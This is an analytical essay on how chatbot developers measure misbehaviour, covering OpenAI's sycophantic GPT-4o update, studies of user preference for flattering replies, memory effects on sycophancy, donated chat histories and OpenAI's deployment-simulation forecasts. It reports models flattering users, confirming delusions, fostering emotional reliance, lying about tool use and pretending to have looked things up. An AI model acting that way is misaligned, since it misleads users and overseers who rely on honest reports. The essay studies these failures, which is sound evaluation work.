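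OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. That seems right about this launch, but it doesn't show that expert impressions are generally more reliable. To judge that, we'd need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The testers did have two advantages over the users, because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and could report a problem that none of the metrics covered.

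### Thumbs-up as a training reward

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

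Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man asks whether to quit his job and open a café. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the totals are

$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8 + 0.3w \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.7w$$

and the flattering reply wins once $w$ exceeds 0.5. The main signal still favours candour, but it no longer decides the outcome. Training repeats this comparison across a huge number of replies, so even a modest preference among users could produce a model that flatters almost everyone.

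People usually rate a reply when they read it, before they can know whether its advice was good. If the woman with the difficult manager gets a reply saying that she is right, along with a draft of an angry email, she might give it a thumbs up on Tuesday because she feels understood. If the email ruins her review on Thursday, she is unlikely to change the rating. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback of this kind.

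The A/B test couldn't independently check the new reward, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to decide whether it had improved. BlenderBot 3x had a similar problem, since crowdworkers' ratings shaped both its training and its main test.

It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's teams blamed giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's own account was more cautious and included changes to memory and newer training data as possible contributors. In some cases, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse. A test that starts with a blank conversation would miss this effect.

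### The wrong users or the wrong measure

OpenAI may have tested the update on the wrong people, or it may have measured the wrong thing. A larger and more varied A/B test would fix the first problem but not the second.

The best evidence for the first explanation is that test users liked HH while the public reaction was hostile. But The New York Times attributes that hostility to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings about it or related behaviour in about 10.0%. OpenAI's account includes no ratings from after the launch, so outsiders can't check whether the public as a whole liked HH less than the test users had.

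Even a perfectly representative test could have failed to predict the backlash. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 of them would complain publicly about a ridiculous reply, a test on 50,000 people would produce an average of 0.5 complaints, and the full release would produce 5,000. The public also had reason to look for changes, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced on X that the update improved the model's personality, whereas people in an A/B test often don't know that they have a new version.

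The second explanation fits better with what happened before and after HH. GG, the version OpenAI restored, had been in general use since late March. Altman later described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and The New York Times reports that GG was one of them. OpenAI had had weeks to notice GG's sycophancy in ordinary use, by far more people than any A/B test would include. Yet it still treated GG as the safe version to go back to, so having more users was evidently not enough.

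The choice of users still matters for detecting rare harms, which a small A/B test could miss as easily as the four-week ChatGPT trial. But a test that measured only whether users liked the replies could have been misleading even if thousands of them were becoming delusional or suicidal.

### Whether people prefer replies that agree with them

If approval is a poor measure, other groups should also favour validating replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with paid participants. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight turns with a model instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unacceptable.

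For the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues recruited 1,713 people through Prolific, according to their 2025 preprint. They screened out 881 because participants needed to have had a conflict very similar to one of four examples. Participants received $4 for 20 minutes. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the sycophantic replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
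|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People preferred the sycophantic replies in both experiments. The replies affected their judgement much less when the conflict was their own than when it was assigned, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about their own. But the experiments also differed in the conflicts themselves and the amount of conversation, so the assigned scenario may not explain the whole difference.

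These participants were paid and had no immediate need for advice, yet they favoured agreement just as OpenAI's test users had. Cheng and colleagues also measured how the replies affected people's judgement, which OpenAI's A/B test did not measure. They could therefore find a problem in commissioned conversations that OpenAI had missed in organic ones.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much people like flattery itself. Some participants may have just disliked a model that condemned them. Neither of the GPT-4o versions OpenAI was choosing between had instructions to call users' behaviour unacceptable, so the preference for HH may have been weaker than these results suggest. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which makes a neutral condition hard to create.

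Asking users directly whether a model flatters them might not help much, because users who mistake agreement for impartiality have no reason to report it as a fault. In the live chat, participants called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

Organic conversations provide similar evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. They called this disempowerment potential. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, for example by confirming a user's theory that relatives and government agents were stalking them.

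To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across subjects, so it isn't just because users give more thumbs-downs to failed code.

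Ratings were well below average for conversations in which users appeared to have actually acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and quickly regretted it. These low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

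Thumbs ratings come only from people who choose to click, and Anthropic warns that these people may not be typical users and probably rate mostly very good or very bad conversations. Each rating also applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less validating reply. Cheng's experiments help with that comparison because they assigned replies at random, while Sharma's data come from people with real problems. Their results agree, so it is unlikely that OpenAI was just unlucky with its test users.

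Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. This selection didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. A reward that includes honesty may therefore avoid the increase in such replies that raw thumbs data can encourage, but this one didn't reduce them much either.

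### What OpenAI measures now

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the A/B test looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly.

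OpenAI was using the sycophancy tests by August. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies in conversations that resembled real ones for sycophancy and used the scores as a training reward. On a fixed set of such conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

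This is further evidence that the measure was the problem in April, since A/B tests with ordinary users could detect a difference in sycophancy once OpenAI examined the replies themselves. The fixed test had shown a drop of about 64%, so in this case prepared conversations predicted the change in real use fairly well. But if OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and for both measurements, some of the measured improvement may come from sycophantic replies that the method misses.

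In October, OpenAI described work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, reports that OpenAI's standard checks before release now cover mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI also measured bad replies in these areas during A/B tests, but warned that the estimates were very uncertain because such replies are rare and the tests were small.

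For example, suppose a new model raises the rate of bad replies from 2 to 3 in 10,000, and OpenAI checks 20,000 replies from each version. It would expect 4 bad replies from the old model and 6 from the new one. The standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{4+6} \approx 3.2$, which is larger than the expected difference of 2, so chance could easily hide the 50% increase. OpenAI therefore also tests models before launch on prepared conversations that are much more likely to go wrong, and continues measuring after launch.

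GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, both on the prepared conversations and, with low confidence, in the A/B test. It still did better than the August version. OpenAI was clearly using the new measures, but it released the model despite the small decline while continuing to investigate. The addendum includes no impressions from expert testers, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI now gives their doubts more weight than it did in April.

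OpenAI still had reasons to care about users' approval. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt that they had lost a friend. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

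## Paying people for conversations they would have had anyway

OpenAI said in its explanation of the GPT-4o incident that ChatGPT's memory of a user had sometimes made sycophancy worse. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because public logs mostly contain short conversations and a crowdworker acting out a scenario has no history with the chatbot. Some researchers have therefore paid for conversations that people have for their own purposes, either by giving them a chatbot for daily use or by buying conversations they have already had.

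### Two weeks with a study chatbot

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited US students who already used chatbots regularly. For two weeks, the students were to use a study website for any text question they would normally ask ChatGPT or a similar model. The website ran GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, in one continuous conversation. Students who completed the study and an hour-long final survey received a $75 gift card. The researchers analysed data from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 queries each.

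The topics look much more like ordinary use than PRISM's do. One student asked 29 questions about the health of dairy calves, and another planned a road trip around thrift stores. Students also wanted help with programming and statistics, which never came up in PRISM.

The study still affected how participants used the chatbot. Their instructions were to aim for at least 15 minutes a day, so some may have chatted to fill the time. The website couldn't handle images, and it kept everything in one thread, whereas most chatbots let people start a new conversation for each question.

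### The same questions with and without a history

Jain and colleagues used these histories to test five models. They took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They had ChatGPT rewrite each post as a short question that any student might ask. In one, the user took a free hotel room while a friend without a visa spent 17 hours in the airport.

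Each model answered the questions with no history and with three kinds of added context. The first was a student's own two weeks of conversation. The second was a memory profile, a summary of the student's personality in up to 20 sentences, along with an instruction to use it. The third was a set of conversations of the same length that ChatGPT had invented for another dataset and that contained nothing about the student. GPT-4o judged whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers counted replies that didn't as sycophantic. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample of 300 replies.

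The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without a history and the change in percentage points with each kind of context. A dagger marks changes that could be due to chance.

| Model | No history | Invented conversations | Own conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1† | +2† | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5† | +3† |
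| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6† |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

Memory affected the five models so differently that their ranking changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic without a history, but with memory profiles it was among the most sycophantic, finding no fault more than 70% of the time. A company that chose Gemini based on tests with blank conversations could have chosen badly if its product remembers users.

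The changes in the table describe a narrower group than they seem to. The statistical analysis had separate terms for men and for liberals, so each figure for the students' own conversations or memory profiles is strictly an estimate for participants who were neither. Only eight of the 38 were. Nineteen were men, 17 were liberal and six were both, so the average change for Gemini with memory profiles is

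$$45 - 7.6\times\tfrac{19}{38} - 2.9\times\tfrac{17}{38} + 13.2\times\tfrac{6}{38} \approx 42$$

points, which is close to the headline figure. For GPT-5.1 the same calculation gives about 6 points instead of 3. A supplementary analysis in the paper, which covers all the kinds of context together, also puts the increase at 6 points and finds it statistically significant. GPT-5.1 was much less affected than Gemini, but it probably wasn't immune.

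### Whether the history has to be real

Some of the increase had nothing to do with the students. Invented conversations made Gemini 9 points more sycophantic, nearly as much as the students' own conversations did. They raised Llama's rate by 15 points, but this figure comes from only 17 of the 38 invented histories, because Llama produced gibberish with the rest. A long conversation on any topic can evidently change how some models judge the user's behaviour.

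The memory profiles also came with an instruction to take the user's personality into account. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions influence sycophancy more than the history does. They could have tested this by giving the models a stranger's profile, or the instruction with an empty profile. They also didn't try histories that crowdworkers wrote from assigned scenarios. The experiment is good evidence that tests without a history can badly underestimate sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the history has to be organic.

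A second test depended more on who the students were. They read short explanations of government policies from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, some written with the student's history and some without, and rated how closely each matched their own political views. Adding the history made no significant difference overall. But the explanations moved closer to a student's views when the student judged that the model could guess those views accurately. The difference between no guess and a very accurate one was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. If crowdworkers had acted out scenarios instead, the models would have been guessing the politics of invented people.

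### What 38 students cannot show

The researchers added the same ten questions about conflicts to every student's history. This made the comparison fair, but it meant the test used assigned scenarios instead of questions the students had asked themselves. The questions had also lost much of their detail. In one, someone asks a friend whose hair keeps ending up in the food to wear a hairnet. The person asking doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, so a model that finds no fault may be right. This probably affects the first column of the table more than the changes, since the questions were the same throughout. But none of the percentages estimates how often people get sycophantic advice in real use, where they aren't always at fault and don't always ask for a verdict.

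Thirty-eight people are also too few to include rare kinds of user. A random group of 38 has a 68% chance of missing a kind that makes up one user in 100. This group wasn't random either, since the students came from 11 US colleges and over a third of the 80 applicants invited chose not to enrol. Jain and colleagues couldn't tell which topics made the models more agreeable, and they expect longer histories to have stronger effects.

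### Buying old conversations

*Bowling with ChatGPT* describes how 300 Prolific users sold researchers conversations they had already had. The participants used their right under European data protection law to request a copy of their personal data from OpenAI. They then uploaded the conversations to the researchers' website, without the file containing their name and contact details. They were paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for optional files. The average person uploaded 461 conversations, so they received about a cent for each. The payment couldn't have influenced what they had typed months or years earlier.

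One of the optional files listed the conversations a participant had shared with other people. Researchers could use it to compare shared and private conversations, which isn't possible with ShareChat.

Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify. Only 837 of the 2.6 million users in a later, larger version of WildChat met that standard. The table compares averages for 300 of them with those for the donors.

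| | Frequent WildChat users | ChatGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per person | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Duration of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

The average of 16.6 hours presumably covers the time from the first message to the last, including breaks. A few threads that people reopened after weeks raise the average. If the woman with the difficult manager went back to her Tuesday conversation on Thursday evening to say how the review went, the conversation would count as lasting two days.

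*Bowling with ChatGPT* argues that WildChat suffers from an observer effect because its users knew their conversations would be shared. That may be true, but the table doesn't measure it, because ChatGPT is also a different product. It keeps old conversations and lets people talk aloud, so people would probably use it differently even if nobody were watching in either place.

### How people's use changed over the years

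Nearly 95% of the people in that version of WildChat had only one conversation, so the donated histories are better for studying how people changed over time. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The share who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% to over 90%. People followed ChatGPT's suggestions about how to continue in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and almost 50% afterwards. Much of that increase came from the product, because the new model made such suggestions more often.

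The first two figures would have risen even if people had only used ChatGPT more. Suppose someone treats it as a companion in 2% of their messages. With 20 messages a month, the chance of at least one such message is 33%, and with 60 messages it is 70%. The average share of companion messages also rose, from 5.7% to 9.1%, so there was probably some real change, but much less than the monthly figures suggest.

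The donors had also kept using ChatGPT. The entry requirements excluded anyone who tried it for a month in 2023 and gave up. The histories are therefore a poor guide to how a typical new user will behave after two years, since many will have stopped by then.

Long chat histories don't solve the problem that users choose whether to speak or type, either. Donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of voice exchanges and 13.7% of other exchanges. *Bowling with ChatGPT* suggests that speaking makes it easier to treat ChatGPT this way, but people who want company may prefer to talk. The same is possible in OpenAI's own logs.

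### Who refuses to donate

*Bowling with ChatGPT* doesn't report how many people declined. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could measure this in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* because they surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a website for talking to invented characters, before offering $20 more for conversation histories. Only 237 (21%) provided them, although users could choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive passages.

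Donors were more willing to disclose personal things to chatbots than people who refused to donate, and had lower well-being. Single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating. But people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to donate, other things being equal. Users may therefore confide less, and use the site more heavily, than the donated chats suggest. Donors left in some embarrassing material, since 68.0% of the donated sessions included romantic or intimate roleplay, but how much they removed is unknown.

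Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences with a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and uses that estimate to correct the results. They based the estimate on age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but left out disclosure, intensity and well-being, three of the best predictors of who donated. The method can account for unmeasured differences, but only under strong assumptions about how they relate to the outcome.

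*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found more reassuring results at a later stage. Of 2,884 eligible weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific, 767 (27%) had completed an earlier study and donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers then asked those 767 for their Prolific work records, and 425 agreed. Those who agreed and those who didn't had used ChatGPT almost equally often, with medians of 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day. But everyone in this comparison had already donated their ChatGPT histories, so it is weak evidence about the other 2,117 eligible users, who may have had something to hide or may have found the process too much trouble.

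People's willingness to donate also depends on what researchers ask for. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026), 91.7% of 205 Swiss residents donated questions they had just asked a study chatbot about upcoming referendums. Those who could limit how researchers used their data did so. In *Me Among Us* (2026), 37.5% of students declined to donate their calendars after looking through them. People have less to lose by giving away a few questions about a referendum than a record of where they have been. Donors also can't always withdraw their data. Participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of full ChatGPT histories, were told that they couldn't have their data deleted on request later, because the researchers kept no record of whose was whose.

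### What people do when nobody has asked yet

The histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected show the advantage of asking for conversations after they have happened. The researchers matched 408 people's ChatGPT messages to the times of their 712,930 Prolific submissions, to see how often paid participants had used ChatGPT to answer studies. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of submissions, far below the roughly 30% that Veselovsky and colleagues estimated for a summarising task. The low rate makes it less likely that chatbots wrote many of the messages in studies such as PRISM. The true rate may be higher, since 76.5% of these people also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have.

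Although the donors rarely used ChatGPT to help with studies, 68% of the 408 had done so at least once. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The donors were all weekly ChatGPT users, which explains some of the difference. Few of the workers seem to have lied, because the figure rose only to 14% with a version of the question that hid individual answers. Some may have forgotten, or may not have counted a single question to ChatGPT as help. A study chatbot could hardly have revealed this behaviour, because few people would use one researcher's website to answer another researcher's questions.

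Jain's students knew from the start that researchers would collect their messages. They could delete any they wanted to keep out of the study, and six of them deleted 14 in total, about 0.4% of what the students sent. They may have held back more than that, because a student with an embarrassing symptom could ask her usual chatbot instead, and the study wouldn't record it. Donors can also withhold conversations by deleting them from their accounts before requesting their data, but they have to remember what is there.

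Combining the two designs would show how much people withhold from a study chatbot. If Jain and colleagues had also asked the students for their ChatGPT histories from before and during the study, they could have seen which kinds of questions the students stopped asking in their own accounts and which they kept asking there. Some students would have refused, possibly those with the most to keep private.

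## Predicting a model's failures from real ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI already holds the conversations of ChatGPT users who let it use them to improve its models, so it doesn't need people to donate their chat histories. In June 2026 it described deployment simulation, a way to predict from these conversations how often a new model will misbehave (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). This Williams works at OpenAI and is not the Williams who evaluated AT&T's bus system. In deployment simulation, the new model writes the next reply in organic conversations that users had with an older model.

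### How the replay works

Suppose the woman with the difficult manager asked ChatGPT for advice while it was running GPT-5.2. It suggested a relaxed chat with her manager, and she answered that the manager was the problem and the review was in two days. To test GPT-5.4, OpenAI could remove everything after her second message and have GPT-5.4 reply to it. Another model would then check the new reply, which the woman would never see, for misbehaviour.

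OpenAI does this with hundreds of thousands of conversations, in five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and delete everything after each message.
2. The new model replies to each one, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
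4. Researchers fix the list of behaviours and the instructions for the grading model, which counts how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders score the new model's real conversations, and researchers compare the two sets of rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. They excluded business accounts, OpenAI employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had refused to let OpenAI train on their data. The sample is organic, but it leaves out some of the people who care most about privacy and any conversation in which someone uploaded a file, such as a lab result or a contract. The check after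 release had the same gaps, so it couldn't reveal any errors they caused.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The list didn't include sycophancy. The closest entries were encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, so a replay with this list could have missed much of the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, unless the audit for new behaviours had detected it.

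The forecasts predict what the grading model will flag. If that model misses a certain kind of harassment, it will miss it both before and after the release, so the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates are both too low.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April predictions. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

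They compared the replay with two simpler methods. One assumes each behaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real users' prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The prompts cover only disallowed content, and nine categories over three releases give 27 cases in which a behaviour could become more or less common.

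| Cases | Replay predicted the direction | Challenging Prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
| The 13 in which the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| The 14 smaller changes | 8 | 9 |

OpenAI emphasises the 92% and 54% figures. In five of the 13 large changes, the replay was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. But all five come from two categories, help with violent wrongdoing (two) and extremism (three). Every model passed every difficult prompt on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong each time. This is a real weakness of the difficult prompts, since a test that every model passes can't predict anything. Without extremism, though, the replay would be right on nine of ten large changes and the difficult prompts on seven. Across all tracked behaviours, including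 the dishonest ones, the replay got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

A forecast of the rate itself is more demanding. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
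| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which nobody could have done from GPT-5.2's record alone. It missed a rise of similar size in emotional reliance. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had looked something up. The replay predicted that this behaviour would fall steeply, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

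OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases, with the worst errors about ten times larger. Predicted and real rates also correlated strongly (0.91, on a logarithmic scale). This is less impressive than it sounds, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knew only which ones were common would also get a high correlation.

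Assuming no change turned out to be hard to beat. To compare the methods, the researchers scored each forecast rate $p$ against the number $K$ of flagged replies among the $N$ they checked:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big]$$

The score is higher when the forecast made the actual count less likely, so lower is better. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence that it generally beats the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. Excluding only invented facts would have put the replay ahead, while excluding only lying about tools would have left it much further behind. The 20 categories are too few and too uneven in size to show which method is better overall.

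The replay came closer to the real rate than assuming no change did for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most for a launch decision, which is reasonable, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much. Splitting the results this way also favours the replay, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold for every behaviour in the first group. A developer who expects little to change would do about as well with the old rates. The replay is worth running because it can warn of changes that the old rates can't show, though some of its warnings will be false.

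The replay's rates were closer to the outcomes than the difficult prompts' estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the prompts' estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the March forecasts, the only ones they made before the release, the replay's advantage could have been chance (p = 0.13).

The audit for unknown behaviours has had one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found it before that release. They ran the audit after the release, on a behaviour that was fairly common, and call the evidence limited. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new.

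### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the people using the new model ask for different things, or because the model behaves differently in the test environment from how it behaves in the product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages sent to GPT-5.2, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it answers messages sent to GPT-5.4, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

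$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the whole error. The first factor on the right is the error from changing only the conversations, and the second is the error from changing only the environment. If one factor is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. So even with the right conversations, the replay produced calculator hacking at no more than about an eighth of its real rate. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

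The two mixes of conversations compared here were very similar, so this result is consistent with the earlier sections, where the mix mattered so much. Both came from the same product, a few months apart, and OpenAI filtered them in the same way. The result shows that ChatGPT's users didn't change much between two releases. Replacing those users with crowdworkers instructed to discuss a controversy would be a far bigger change, and the experiment gives no evidence that it would be harmless.

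The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers sampled from the whole period of each earlier release, but now think the most recent weeks would have worked better. Their check on GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after its release. Early users of a new model may behave differently from later ones, as the first real callers did on the bus timetable line that Turunen and colleagues studied.

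Agents are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other computers, and nobody can restore all those machines to their earlier state. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions from its own employees, who were paid for their work but not for the conversations. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the model simulating the tools had access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services.

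OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Both forecasts compare one replay with another, so any fault the replays share should largely cancel. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold, which suggests that the environment had improved. That figure doesn't account for changes in what users ask. OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, which would have been the real test, because it had changed the method too much since making them.

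### What the user would have said next

The replay stops after one reply. In the example, GPT-5.4 answers a woman who is already annoyed by GPT-5.2's suggestion of a relaxed chat. If GPT-5.4 had handled the conversation from the start, it might have asked about the manager first, and she would have written something else. The Let's Go team gave the same reason for letting other researchers test their changes on live callers instead of recordings.

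This will sometimes matter little. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But their graders looked only at the last reply, and many of the tracked behaviours, such as inventing a search result, can happen in a single message. Dependence on a chatbot builds up over weeks, and sycophancy may too, when a model adapts to a user who likes to be agreed with.

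Going further would require someone to play the user, and models do this badly. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replayed people's recorded coding sessions with a simulated user and asked those people how the simulated user differed from them. Some said it was wordier and more formal than they were, and others said it kept asking for the same thing when they would have stopped. Liu and colleagues had found the same wordiness in simulated WildChat users.

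### What this says about paid testers

None of the methods OpenAI compared used paid conversations. The 92% and 54% figures come from a random sample of ordinary users' conversations and a set of ordinary users' prompts that OpenAI picked for difficulty, so they are only indirect evidence about paid evaluators.

The difficult prompts resemble expert testing in one respect, their focus on hard cases, and the results for non-violent crime show how this focus can mislead. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of the difficult prompts in that category, and GPT-5.4 to none. From that improvement, the researchers' formula predicted that GPT-5.4 would give 0.7 bad replies per 100,000 in real use. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2 and close to the 12.0 predicted by replaying real conversations. A developer can fix the failures it knows about while failures in ordinary use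 continue. The formula was also weak because it was fitted to only three earlier models in each category.

If selecting organic prompts for difficulty makes them this much worse for estimating how common failures are, prompts that experts write to be difficult are probably no better. This is an inference, and it applies even less to crowdworkers' conversations, which tend to be too easy.

The difficult prompts are also useful for testing whether a model will give instructions that could help someone kill many people, where one success is enough. *GPT-5.6*, an outside commentary on that model's system card, welcomed the shift towards real traffic on the grounds that a trick for extracting hateful statements matters little if such statements are rare in practice. That seems right for insults, but it doesn't hold for such dangerous instructions. OpenAI presents the replay as an addition to expert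 testing, and says it can't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

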